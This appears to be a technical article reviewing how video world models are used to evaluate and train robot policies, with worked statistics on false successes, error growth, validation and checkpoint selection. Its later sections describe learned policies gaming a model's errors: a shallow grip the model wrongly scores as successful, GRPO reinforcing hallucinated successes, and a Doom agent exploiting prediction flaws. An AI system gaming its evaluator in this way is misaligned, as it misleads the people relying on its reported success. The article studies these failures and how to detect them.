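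1X's network predicts a success score along with the video, in four-second clips, so the company doesn't use a separate judge model. 1X measures how often that score correctly separates real successes from failures. Guessing would be right half the time. On a task of placing objects on a shelf, the network was right 63 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent after the team added recordings of a different task.

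This is weak evidence about any single attempt, but 1X argues that it is good enough for comparing checkpoints. The company says that if one checkpoint's true success rate is 15 percentage points higher than another's, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time will identify the better one in 90 per cent of cases. By the formula for judge errors, if the model is wrong about 30 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, the 15-point gap shrinks to 6 points. Identifying the better checkpoint nine times in ten then requires about 230 rollouts of each, provided that the error rates are the same for both.

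In Google DeepMind's main comparison, eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy attempted five tasks with a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction included misspelt instructions and some in Spanish. People scored the world model's eight-second rollouts. The team reports that the predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones and ranked the versions accurately, but were too low throughout. If each version made one real attempt per combination, a success rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the real ranking of versions with similar rates is uncertain too.

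RoboWorld has the most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' average scores in its rollouts and their scores on the leaderboard of RoboArena, a comparison that Atreya and colleagues ran across several institutions. Jeon and colleagues started the rollouts from the first images of real attempts in RoboArena. The page for the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, gives the same correlation and a total of 4,188 rollouts, but uses the name WorldArena for the system.

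With eight points, a standard 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.94 to 0.998, so the data don't determine it to three decimal places. The result also depends on how the judge scores the videos. RoboWorld uses a scale from 0 to 5 that gives credit for partial progress. If the mug vanishes from the video just as the gripper touches it, the policy gets 3 points, because the error is in the world model.

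When the team asked for only success or failure instead, the correlation fell to 0.901. With the 0-to-5 scale and Gemini as the judge, it was 0.944, with an interval from about 0.71 to 0.99. Rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist camera to decide whether the task had succeeded, because that view contains the most errors. These figures are all high and support using RoboWorld to rank policies of different strength. They also show that an evaluator has to fix the scoring rules beforehand, as with real trials.

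All six studies concern arms or humanoids. For cars, the Gemini Robotics Team cites similar work by the company Wayve, which also edits scenes in a world model to test safety. Comparable tests of drone policies seem to be rare. In the racing drone Swift's simulator, error models supplemented hand-written physics and were used mainly for training. Video is also awkward for testing drones, because a gust of wind is invisible until the drone has moved.

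### Unusual and dangerous scenes

With a world model, an evaluator can test a policy in a scene that nobody has built. The Gemini Robotics Team used an image editor to change a real overhead photograph, for instance by adding a toy or a coloured cloth. A second version of Veo then generated matching views for the other cameras, and the rollout started from these images.

The team altered the scenes in four ways and predicted how much each change would hurt its best policy. In the predictions, adding small or large toys to the table did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. The team then recreated the scenes with real objects and ran the robot. The predicted order was largely right, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. In the videos, many of the failures seemed to happen because the policy reached for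 a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

The predictions were less useful for comparing versions of the policy on unfamiliar objects, because all the versions did badly and there was little difference to detect.

The team wanted dangerous scenes in which only the robot's movements would reveal the danger. An instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device is unsafe as written, so a filter can reject it without a rollout. "Quick, grab the red block!" is harmless unless someone's hand is next to the block. In one rollout, a hand was there and the gripper touched it. In another, the policy closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it, which could break the screen.

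The team repeated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The world model had therefore revealed real faults without putting anyone at risk. But the published examples are scenes in which the model predicted unsafe behaviour, so they don't show how many dangerous behaviours it missed or how often such accidents would happen in use. Counting the missed behaviours would require real tests of scenes the model predicted to be safe.

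Jeon and colleagues also tried settings further from the laboratory, using edited images of a mine tunnel, an operating room, a spacecraft and other places. The ranking of the eight policies still had a correlation of 0.97 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary scenes, and no robot ran in the new places, so the result shows only that the new surroundings hardly changed the predicted ranking. Their conclusion that the method could be used for testing before robots go to such places doesn't follow, because a world model that left out the effects of a mine's dust and darkness would give the same result.

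### Did GigaWorld-1 compare policies with real robots?

Ma and colleagues' study of GigaWorld-1 is by far the largest, and it has also drawn a pointed criticism. They tested seven video models and collected over 324,000 segments of generated video from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Each attempt, or rollout, contains 20 to 30 segments, so the total is between 11,000 and 16,000 complete rollouts. Three people scored each rollout from 0 to 3. A poor-looking video with the right outcome got 2 points, and a convincing one with the wrong outcome got 1.

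They then checked which automatic measures of video quality predicted these scores. The best predictor was how well objects kept their appearance from frame to frame, with a correlation of 0.88. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a model can achieve perfect stability by generating a still picture whatever the robot does.

A blog review, *GigaWorld-1 / WMBench* (2026), objects that the study never tests whether policies rank the same in a world model as on a real robot. The reviewer also claims that the videos only replay recorded human motions and that "no policy ever drives".

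Ma and colleagues define their main target as the correlation between real and predicted success rates across policies, but the results they report compare tasks and parts of tasks, so they do not show how well the model ranks policies. Their headline improvement of 14.9 per cent is in an average of six video measures, including aesthetic quality, rather than in agreement with real robots.

The GigaWorld-1 paper tests policies in a closed loop, feeding each generated frame back to a policy, which then chooses the next action. One experiment compares the resulting success rates with those of real robots on four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring out fries. GigaWorld-1 came fairly close to the real rates, while models from the competition often predicted too many successes. The study doesn't show that GigaWorld-1 would choose the better of two policies.

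The reviewer's more general point holds regardless. Passing a replay test shows that a world model can predict the effects of recorded actions, but a bad policy will produce actions unlike those in the recordings. The review cites a measurement from the PolaRiS study in which another video model, Ctrl-World, ranked policies poorly, with an MMRV of 0.22. The SIMPLER simulator did better in its original tests, with 0.056. The two figures come from different policies and tasks, but they suggest that the high correlations in other studies may not be typical.

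### What would validate a world model?

Developers make different claims for their systems. Jeon and colleagues present RoboWorld as a possible substitute for real evaluations, citing the correlation between its results and real ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues say they aim only to rank policies in the same order as real trials do, not to replace those trials entirely. 1X wants to test on real robots less often. All of them rely mainly on agreement with past trials as evidence.

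A stricter standard is whether people who use the world model make better decisions. Predictions can correlate closely with real results and still lead people to choose the wrong policy. Suppose policies A, B, C and D actually succeed 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and a world model predicts 80, 85, 60 and 30. The correlation is 0.97, but the makers of the mug arm would install B, with a success rate 10 percentage points below A's. If they had already narrowed the choice to A and B, they would have done better to toss a coin, which gives an expected success rate of 85 per cent. If they had no idea which of the four was best, the world model would still have helped, because choosing at random among all four gives an expected 65 per cent.

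1X comes closest to this standard. In its world model, one policy did better with a larger image-processing network, and one of two ways of choosing actions did better across four other policies. Real tests gave the same result in both cases. The company actually faced these decisions, so they are more relevant than a correlation across old policies. But there were few of them, and 1X doesn't compare them with what its engineers would have chosen without the world model.

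The right test of a learned world model used to choose between policies is whether it leads to better decisions. Better decisions don't show that its predicted success rates are accurate, and the same is true of a hand-built simulator.

If the makers of the mug arm already plan to compare policies in real runs, they could test with little extra work how often a world model picks the better policy. Before each comparison, they would write down which policy does better in the world model, and afterwards they would count how often that policy also did better in the real runs. They would need many comparisons, because even nine correct choices in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 56 per cent.

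## Where a world model's verdict stops being reliable

A world model can rank eight policies almost perfectly on average and still be wrong about the two that an evaluator has to choose between. Every use of such a model assumes that the same actions lead to the same range of outcomes in the model as in reality. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for world models, notes that developers rarely test this assumption directly. The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found that only four of 160 benchmarks carry a prediction through to an executed action. The makers of the mug arm will therefore have to test for themselves where their model stops being reliable.

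### Successes that never happened

Suppose the world model shows every real success correctly, but also shows a share f of real failures as successes. A policy with a true success rate of p then appears to succeed at a rate of

p + (1 − p)f

This is the earlier formula for judge errors with s set to 1, but a better judge won't help here. The video shows the mug on the rack, so even a careful person will score it as a success.

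With an f of 0.3, a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time appears to succeed 93 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time appears to succeed 65 per cent of the time. As with judge errors, poor policies gain the most. The correlation between true and apparent rates is still 1, apart from sampling noise, because the formula is linear. A team that checked only the correlation would miss the problem, and might install a policy that fails half the time, believing that it succeeds 65 per cent of the time.

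A world model's ranking of policies is reliable only if f, the share of failures it shows as successes, is the same for every policy. Suppose policy B actually succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a new policy, E, 70 per cent. When B fails, it usually drops the mug in plain view, which the model predicts well, so f is 0.1. When E fails, it usually closes its fingers just above the rim. In nearly all the training videos a mug rose after the fingers closed, so the model often wrongly shows E lifting the mug, and f is 0.5. B then appears to succeed 82 per cent of the time and E 85 per cent, so the makers choose the worse policy.

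Counting failures shows why. The apparent failure rate is (1 − p)(1 − f), which is 20 × 0.9 = 18 per cent for B and 30 × 0.5 = 15 per cent for E. E looks better than B if the model misses more than 40 per cent of E's failures.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured f for two world models. Four VLAs made 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks, such as handing over a block, in the hand-built simulator RoboTwin. They succeeded 96 times and failed 144 times. The researchers replayed the actions in both world models, and people judged the videos without knowing which model or policy they were watching. An existing model, Ctrl-World, showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes, an f of 18 per cent. The team's own model, DreamTrue, showed 12 as successes, an f of 8 per cent. Over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, the average error in the success rate was 12.92 percentage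 points for Ctrl-World and 7.08 for DreamTrue.

Both models also showed successes as failures, 13 of the 96 for Ctrl-World and 11 for DreamTrue. DreamTrue's success rate was only 0.42 points too high, largely because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled out. How closely they cancel depends on the share of attempts that really succeed. With the same error rates, a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 81 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 16 per cent of the time.

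The error rates also seem to vary across the 24 combinations. If they were constant, DreamTrue's predicted success rate would rise by about 0.80 points for each point of real success, but the team's fitted line rises by 1.03. For Ctrl-World, the corresponding figures are 0.68 and 0.92.

This is useful evidence about f, but its ground truth is another simulator. DreamTrue's training data also included recordings from that simulator, which may have helped it. With ten attempts per combination, a single attempt changes a success rate by ten percentage points.

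### Two ways to train the optimism out

DreamTrue reduced hallucinated success without recording any new failures. It shifted the end point of recorded arm movements so that the gripper might miss. No real video exists of these altered movements, but some wrong predictions are visibly impossible, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. People labelled defects in about 45,000 generated videos, and a vision-language model learned to recognise such defects from a filtered set of these labels. The world model was then trained further using the vision-language model's scores. In 160 test videos of altered movements, people found faulty interactions between robot and object in 48 per cent before this training and 6 per cent after it.

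The videos became much more plausible, but they can still be wrong. For example, a video can show fingers holding a wet mug that would really slip, without looking impossible. The defect detector has no real outcomes for the altered movements, so it can't correct this kind of error.

*Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses real outcomes to train its world model. A small network first learns from real recordings to judge whether a task is complete. It then judges both the generated image and the matching real one, and training penalises the world model whenever the two judgements differ. The team tested policies on four tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap, both in a closed loop with the world model and on real robots. With this supervision, the average correlation between predicted and real success rates rose from 0.602 to 0.885.

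That is a large improvement on real hardware. But each task's correlation is calculated from only nine batches of attempts, and a single correlation of 0.885 from nine points has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.54 to 0.98. The model also predicts touch-sensor readings, which can reveal contact and slipping that a camera misses.

### Right arm, wrong mug

In a generated video, a robot arm may move exactly as commanded while the mug it is handling moves in a way a real mug never would. The action specifies where the arm should go, but the mug's motion depends on contact, which the model has to infer.

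*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with real recordings. Its 335 test episodes show human hands and two types of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the episodes that people performed or controlled, about 40 per cent of attempts failed. Each model received the first image and the recorded actions, and had to reproduce what followed.

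Every model tested placed objects less accurately than arms or hands, for every robot and for people. On one robot, IRASim scored 79 out of 100 for the position of the arm but only 29 for the objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm and 45 for the objects. In one example, the arm followed its real path closely, with a score of 81, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open in the video.

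Duan and colleagues also tested whether each attempt ended in the right state. A vision-language model wrote statements about the real final image, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", and then checked them against the generated one. GE-Sim 2.0, some of whose developers also worked on the benchmark, did best overall on both robots. Over full episodes on the robot where it did better, it scored 73 for position but 60 for outcomes, so roughly two in five of the statements were false of the generated image.

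These scores can't be converted into f, because they mix false successes with false failures and other mistakes. The study also doesn't compare policies' success rates. It does show that predicting the arm well is poor evidence that a model's verdict is correct. The DreamTrue results also suggest this. Before the extra training, almost half of that model's videos contained a faulty interaction, even though it followed the altered arm movements about as closely as it did afterwards (0.87 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

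### How far ahead a prediction holds

Errors at each step also limit how long a rollout can be. One measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the true chance that the mug is still in the gripper after a step is 95 per cent and the model gives 93, the distance is at least 0.02.

Suppose the model's distribution for the next observation is within ε of the true one at every step, whatever has happened so far. Suppose also that a real attempt and a rollout start from the same image and use the same policy.

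1. As long as both have produced the same observations, the policy has the same input in both and chooses its action in the same way.
2. The two distributions for the next observation are at most ε apart. It is therefore possible to pair the random draws so that the observations differ with a probability of at most ε.
3. The chance that they differ at least once in H steps is at most the sum of these probabilities, Hε.
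4. If they never differ, the outcome is the same.

It follows that

|success probability in the model − success probability in reality| ≤ Hε

A 60-second attempt at the mug takes 150 steps in a model like DreamDojo. If ε is 0.001, the predicted success rate is off by at most 15 percentage points. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 150 points, which is useless because a success rate can't be off by more than 100. If the makers can accept an error of 5 points and ε is 0.001, they can run the model for up to 50 steps, or 20 seconds.

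The real error is usually far smaller than this bound. The bound counts a rollout as wrong from the first difference, whether that is a misplaced shadow or a dropped mug. It also leaves out the policy's ability to recover, and false successes and false failures that cancel out. For video, the bound is nearly useless if taken literally, because almost every generated image differs from the real one in some pixel, which puts ε close to 1. It becomes a guide only if ε refers to the few facts that matter, such as where the mug is and whether the fingers are holding it. That guide is still rough, because the policy also reacts to the rest of the image.

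The bound helps explain why contact matters more than elapsed time. If the error varies from step to step, the sum of the individual errors replaces Hε. Suppose the arm moves freely for 146 steps, with an error of 0.0001 each. The other four steps have an error of 0.03 each, and in them the fingers close, the mug leaves the counter, the mug touches the rack and the fingers open. Free movement then contributes about 1.5 percentage points to the bound and contact contributes 12. Waiting above the counter for another minute would add 1.5 points, while moving a second mug would add more than 13. In WorldOracle, the weakest task for GE-Sim 2.0 and other models was picking up fruit, which requires precise contact with small objects.

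### When a model runs on its own images

The length of a rollout still matters in practice, because each generated image becomes input for the next. The bound guarantees nothing after the first deviation, but real rollouts always deviate a little, so much depends on whether the model then enlarges its errors or keeps them small.

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, explain why a world model's errors tend to grow during a rollout. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next images from real earlier ones. In a rollout, it predicts from images it generated itself, which contain faults that never occurred in training. Ctrl-World, for instance, generates five new frames from six earlier ones. If a bowl's outline is slightly wrong in the new frames, the error becomes part of the history for the next five and grows. In one of their examples, a bowl lost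 its shape within seconds. They argue that more ordinary training can't solve this, because the history in that training is always perfect.

To fix this, the team trains the model on its own output. The model generates up to nine clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations from the same point. The team compares each continuation with the real video and reinforces the closest ones. This reduced a standard measure of perceptual error by 14 per cent on the external cameras, and people preferred the new videos 80 per cent of the time. Both results concern how the video looks, so they make longer rollouts more promising but don't show that predicted success rates became more accurate.

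Duan and colleagues measured the decline over time. On the robot they had collected training data for, GE-Sim 2.0's combined score fell from 86 over the first 10 seconds to 63 over 120 seconds. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 27 and 35 over the full 120 seconds. Each score is an average from the start of the episode, so the last seconds alone would score lower. Cosmos 3 scored higher than IRASim for the first 60 seconds and lower from 70 seconds on. A team that used a short test to choose between these two models would therefore pick the worse one for two-minute attempts.

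### A faster setting can spoil the verdict

Many world models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in several passes, called sampling steps. A rollout with fewer steps takes less compute, and the video may look almost as good.

In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested policy evaluation by running three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models and having a vision-language model judge the results. With ten sampling steps, success rates from the three models trained in the more usual way had correlations of 0.49 to 0.57 with the real rates. With two steps, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.21, so the predicted rates contained little information about which policy does better at which task.

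The loss was hard to see in the images. One two-step model had a perceptual error of 0.198, almost the same as the standard ten-step model's 0.194, but its correlation with real success rates was 0.15, compared with the standard model's 0.51. This fits the GigaWorld-1 study's conclusion that consistency over long rollouts and accurate control matter more for judging policies than short-term realism.

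The other two models held up much better, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.67 at two steps. Scardecchia and Yang had changed how these models compress each image into numbers, so that the numbers for the next image were easier to predict. Each correlation comes from a single training run and has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.10, so the ranking of these two is uncertain. The correlations for the other three models fell by much more than noise of that size could explain. An evaluator who validates a model with ten sampling steps and then uses two to save money has to validate it again with two.

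### Actions and scenes missing from the training data

A policy under test will do things that nobody demonstrated. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlayWorld* that this is the main reason world models handle contact badly. Like 1X, they attribute the models' optimism to a shortage of failures in the recordings.

They tested this by letting a robot play. A vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes a task, such as pushing an object forward, and a VLA attempts it. Unusually worded instructions make the VLA's behaviour more varied, so missed grasps, slips and collisions occur without anyone staging them. The system can run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

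The researchers then compared two models, one fine-tuned on six hours of human demonstrations and one on six hours of robot play. For successful interactions, the perceptual error was almost the same, at 0.084 with demonstrations and 0.082 with play. For missed grasps, it was 0.080 with demonstrations and 0.066 with play, or about 18 per cent lower. For slides, slips and collisions, it was 13 to 14 per cent lower with play. Both models were fine-tuned on the same amount of data, so the difference comes from what the recordings contain. The team also reports improvements of up to 40 per cent in predicting failures and evaluating policies.

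Unfamiliar scenes cause errors too. The pixel error of Scardecchia and Yang's standard model was about two and a half times as large on recordings from other robot set-ups as on new recordings from its own dataset. Their best model reduced the error on the other set-ups by about a quarter, but it was still far higher than on familiar ones.

The source of the actions can change which model looks best. Most episodes in WorldOracle contain human-controlled movements, but 60 come from the policy π0.5, which hesitates, jitters and corrects itself. Ctrl-World's outcome score was 27 on these policy episodes, compared with 38 on the full-length human-controlled ones. IRASim's score rose from 42 on the human-controlled episodes to 62 on the policy episodes, slightly above GE-Sim 2.0's 57, although the two models' intervals overlap. The two sets of episodes may also differ in other ways, so the policy's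 style of movement may not explain all of these differences. Still, results from policies are the most relevant for someone who wants to evaluate policies.

### Finding the limit for the mug arm

The makers can look for the point at which their world model fails before they use it to choose anything:

1. Set aside real attempts that the model has not trained on, with many failures among them. They should come from the policies under test or from similar ones.
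2. Decide how many wrong verdicts are acceptable.
3. Replay the recorded actions in the model from the first real image, with the same sampling steps and judge as in the planned evaluation.
4. Count false successes and false failures separately for each policy.
5. Plot the errors against the horizon, the number of contacts, and how unfamiliar the scene and actions are.
6. Stop trusting the model where the errors could exceed the limit, and use real trials beyond that point.
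7. Run the policies in a closed loop too, and compare the success rates, because a policy's reactions to generated images can add errors or correct them.

Failed trials are essential in the first step, because a model that always showed the mug in the rack would match the outcome of 90 per cent of policy A's trials.

The acceptable error depends on the decision. If at most a share e of the verdicts on each policy is wrong, each apparent success rate is off by at most e. The ranking of two policies is guaranteed to be correct only if their true rates differ by more than 2e, again ignoring sampling noise. A and B are 10 points apart, so a correct ranking is guaranteed only if e is below 5 per cent.

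One way to measure novelty is to compare images. Yin and colleagues use a standard image network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then calculate its distance from typical images of successful demonstrations. They use this distance to order their training data, but an evaluator could sort test scenes by a similar distance from the world model's training images. This method will miss some important differences, because a wet mug looks much like a dry one and a grip two centimetres too high changes only a few pixels. The makers should therefore also record physical differences, such as grip height and the mug's material.

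Suppose a team replays 100 attempts with ordinary mugs and 100 with glass mugs, which are rare in the training data. At three points in each rollout, they check whether the predicted mug is in the same place as the real one: on the counter, in the gripper, on the rack or somewhere else. The results below are invented.

| Time since the start | Wrong with ordinary mugs | Wrong with glass mugs |
|---|---|---|
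| 15 seconds | 4 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| 30 seconds | 7 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| 60 seconds | 16 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

The makers have set an error limit of 10 per cent and want the whole 95 per cent interval to be below it. With 4 errors in 100, the exact interval ends at 9.9 per cent, so the model passes for ordinary mugs at 15 seconds. With 7 errors in 100, it ends at 13.9 per cent, so the model fails. The makers could use this model to find policies that are bad at gripping ordinary mugs. They could not use it to judge whether a mug ends up on the rack, or use it for glass mugs at all.

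Collecting those 200 attempts takes the arm about nine and a half hours. As with a judge model, measuring f takes longer for good policies because they fail less often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that f is below 10 per cent, the makers need at least 29 real failures, none of which the model shows as a success. Policy A takes about 290 trials to produce 29 failures and B takes about 145. The total of 435 is more than the 398 trials needed to compare A and B directly.

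Validation on this scale is worthwhile only if the makers reuse the model for many policies. Failures from older, worse policies are easier to collect, but f may differ for them. The makers can also use real trials to correct a predicted success rate instead of rejecting it. If they then train a policy inside the model, they will need to repeat the whole check, since the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors.

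### Can a model flag its own errors?

The makers would have much less work if the model could flag its unreliable predictions. One common method is to train several copies from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Another is to estimate the uncertainty within a single model.

Both methods can fail where the makers most need them. If mugs rise after every grasp in the training data, five copies may all predict that the mug will rise after a bad grasp. Their agreement makes the uncertainty look low, even though all five are wrong. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same general criticism in *World Action Verifier*, where they say such estimates are fairly reliable when a model has plenty of data and is already accurate, and much less reliable when it has little data.

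Their alternative splits a prediction into two questions. Does the predicted next state look like something that could follow from the current one? And could the given action have produced that change? In symbols,

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) × p(a | s, s′)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The first factor needs no record of actions, so ordinary videos can provide the training data. The second requires an inverse model, which looks at the states before and after a change and infers the action. This can be easier than predicting the whole next state, because only a few features may reveal the action.

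Liu and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified linear world. Their lower bound on the ratio of the two models' errors contains the factor

(d_s + d_a) / (2d_z) × d_s / d_a

where d_s is the number of values that describe the whole state, d_a the number that describe the action, and d_z the number that are enough to infer the action. With 100, 7 and 10, it comes to about 76 in favour of the inverse model. Two more factors, for randomness and the amount of data, can raise or lower this advantage.

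The full method proposes several plausible future states, infers an action that should lead to each, and uses the world model to predict each action's result. The robot then carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and adds the real result to the training data. In nine simulated tasks, the method needed about half as much data as competing methods, and policies trained with the improved models performed over 22 per cent better.

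So World Action Verifier is a way to choose which real data to collect, and its results are not a test of whether a rollout's verdict is right. It could also miss the hallucinated success described above. Suppose the proposed future shows a raised arm holding a mug. The inverse model may infer the action from the arm alone. If the world model then wrongly predicts that the mug rises with the arm, the prediction matches the proposal and the error goes undetected.

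Separate checkers can look for impossible events in the finished video, and some can decline to give a verdict. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for generated videos in general. The checker lists the physical events that a text prompt requires, measures them with tools such as object tracking, and classes the video as plausible, implausible or undecided. It found 228 of the 304 flaws that a person had marked in 149 videos, while the language model it uses found 222 when given a single direct prompt. An "undecided" verdict would be useful for robot rollouts in which a mug disappears behind the arm. But the checker missed a quarter of the flaws even on these videos, which the team had used to develop it, and the test didn't count false alarms.

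The makers can test any of these warning signals on the attempts they have already replayed. Suppose the model showed 20 of 100 real failures as successes, and the signal flagged 12 of those 20, along with 20 failures that the model had shown correctly. Of the 68 unflagged failures, 8 would still look like successes, so f would fall from 20 to about 12 per cent. That is still above the 10 per cent limit, and the makers would also have to run the flagged cases on the real arm.

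## Choosing or training a policy inside the world model

Suppose the makers' world model passes its checks, and its predicted success rates are usually within about 5 percentage points of the real ones. That accuracy applies to policies the makers picked without looking at the predictions. If they use the predictions to choose or train a policy, they will tend to end up with one whose predicted success rate is too high, because a search for high predictions selects for errors in a policy's favour as well as for good policies.

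### The best of twenty checkpoints

A training run has produced twenty checkpoints, all of which would really succeed 80 per cent of the time. The world model's errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of n predictions is on average

μ + σ × m(n)

where μ is the true rate, σ the standard deviation of the errors and m(n) the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty draws, m is about 1.87, so the best-looking checkpoint appears to succeed 80 + 5 × 1.87 = 89 per cent of the time. With 100 checkpoints, m is 2.51 and the figure is between 92 and 93 per cent. The checkpoints are all equally good, so choosing has gained nothing.

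More rollouts reduce only random error. Even with a perfect world model, scores from 64 rollouts per checkpoint would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 1,000 rollouts would cut it to 1.3.

The makers can remove this illusion by running new real trials after they choose the winner. These trials had no influence on the choice, so they succeed 80 per cent of the time on average. If 80 of 100 succeed, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 71 to 87 per cent, which rules out 89. The 100 trials take the mug arm 4 hours and 43 minutes, while 100 trials of every checkpoint would take more than 94 hours. Fifty trials would be too few, because the interval for 40 successes in 50 extends to almost 90 per cent.

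The trials lose this advantage if the makers also use them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose the five best-looking checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and the makers run 50 real trials on each and report the highest score. Each score has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the highest will average about 87 per cent. Even if every trial is judged correctly, the makers have picked the luckiest set of trials, and they need new ones to measure the chosen checkpoint's success rate.

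Choosing a checkpoint with the world model is still worthwhile if the checkpoints' true success rates differ enough. If those rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's predicted rate will be about 93 per cent. Half of the variation in the predictions comes from real differences between checkpoints, so on average half of the winner's lead is real, and its true rate is about 87 per cent. That is 7 points better than a random pick, although the predicted rate is too high. If the true rates have a standard deviation of just 2 points, the winner's predicted rate is 10 points above the average, but its true rate is only 1.4 points above it.

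### Why training is harder on the model

Training a policy inside the world model searches far more than twenty candidates. The policy can also learn to trigger the same error in the model repeatedly.

Suppose the arm can grip a mug in two ways. A careful grip succeeds 85 per cent of the time, as the model predicts. A shallow grip near the rim succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 90. The initial policy uses the shallow grip in 2 per cent of its attempts, so its predicted success rate is 85.1 per cent and its real rate is 84.1. The makers could check this policy thoroughly and find hardly anything wrong with the model.

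Training then makes the shallow grip more common because it has the higher predicted success rate. Once the policy uses it every time, the predicted rate is 90 per cent and the real rate is 40 per cent. The world model hasn't changed, but its error in predicting this policy's success rate has grown from 1 percentage point to 50.

Several recent systems train with a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of rollouts from the same starting image, and a judge gives each a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The method then calculates each rollout's advantage:

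A = (R − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes actions from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and actions from the other rollouts less likely. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If both successes are hallucinated and use the shallow grip, the update makes that grip more likely, and the next group of rollouts will probably contain more hallucinated successes.

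Other methods use the world model's gradients, which show how a small change in the policy would change the predicted result. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains a policy this way. It warns that a model trained only on successful demonstrations represents failed states in almost the same way as successful ones, so the policy gets only a small penalty for a mistake. *WorldGuide* therefore first trains the world model on many failures, including some paired with similar successes.

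### Fireballs that never came

The problem is older than VLAs. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The agent practised entirely inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. In the least random version of the network, it survived for almost 2,100 time steps, but in the actual game it lasted fewer than 200, about as long as an agent that moved at random.

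Ha and Schmidhuber made the network's predictions more random, so that the agent could no longer rely on a particular error. At the best setting, it survived for about 900 steps in the network and 1,100 in the game. Increasing the randomness further made the agent worse.

In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues limited how far ahead the model had to predict. Their method starts from states that a robot has actually visited, predicts a short stretch from each and trains the policy on those stretches. The starting states are spread over whole attempts, so the policy still practises every part of the task. The method also keeps retraining the model as the policy changes. By the bound Hε from the previous section, predicting 10 steps instead of 150 reduces the largest possible error by a factor of 15. The robots in their experiments were simulated.

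### Results on real robots

Since 2025, several groups have trained VLAs by reinforcement learning inside video world models and then tested them on real robots. The policy first learns from human demonstrations and makes a limited number of real attempts. The researchers use these attempts to fine-tune the world model and train a judge. The policy then practises only in the world model until its final test.

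In *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a robot had to fit a square piece over a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two types of arm for tasks such as putting bread in a toaster and folding a towel. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended that system to policies that use several cameras, and trained a single policy on six tasks.

| Study | Real attempts used for the world model | Success before | Success after | Real test trials per policy |
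|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, WMPO, one task | 128 | 53% | 70% | 30 |
| Jiang and colleagues, WoVR, three tasks on a Franka arm | 360 | 51.1% | 80.0% | 90 |
| Jiang and colleagues, WoVR, three tasks on a Piper arm | 570 | 15.5% | 28.9% | 90 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WoVR+, six tasks | 720 | 39.2% | 55.8% | 120 |

All four results favour training in the world model. WMPO's is the weakest, because two equally good policies could easily score 16 and 21 out of 30. In the Franka result, successes rose from 46 to 72 out of 90, a difference much too large to be luck.

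Selection may have inflated WoVR's "before" figures. The researchers compared several checkpoints on the real robot, started from the best one and reported its performance. If they reported the same trials they had used to choose it, those figures are probably a little too high, and the real improvement is larger than the table shows.

The real attempts might have improved the policy even without a world model. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training another policy directly on the same attempts, and it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. WMPO succeeded 70 per cent of the time, which is only three more successes in 30 trials. Their simulated tests are stronger evidence because they used 128 starting states for each of four tasks. Average success in those tests rose from 33.6 to 47.1 per cent with the world model, but only to 37.3 per cent with the best method that learned directly from the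 same number of attempts.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, separate the two effects on a real arm. Their policy imitates successful attempts, both real and generated by a world model. Its success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, and they attribute 11.6 of those to the generated attempts. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from real data.

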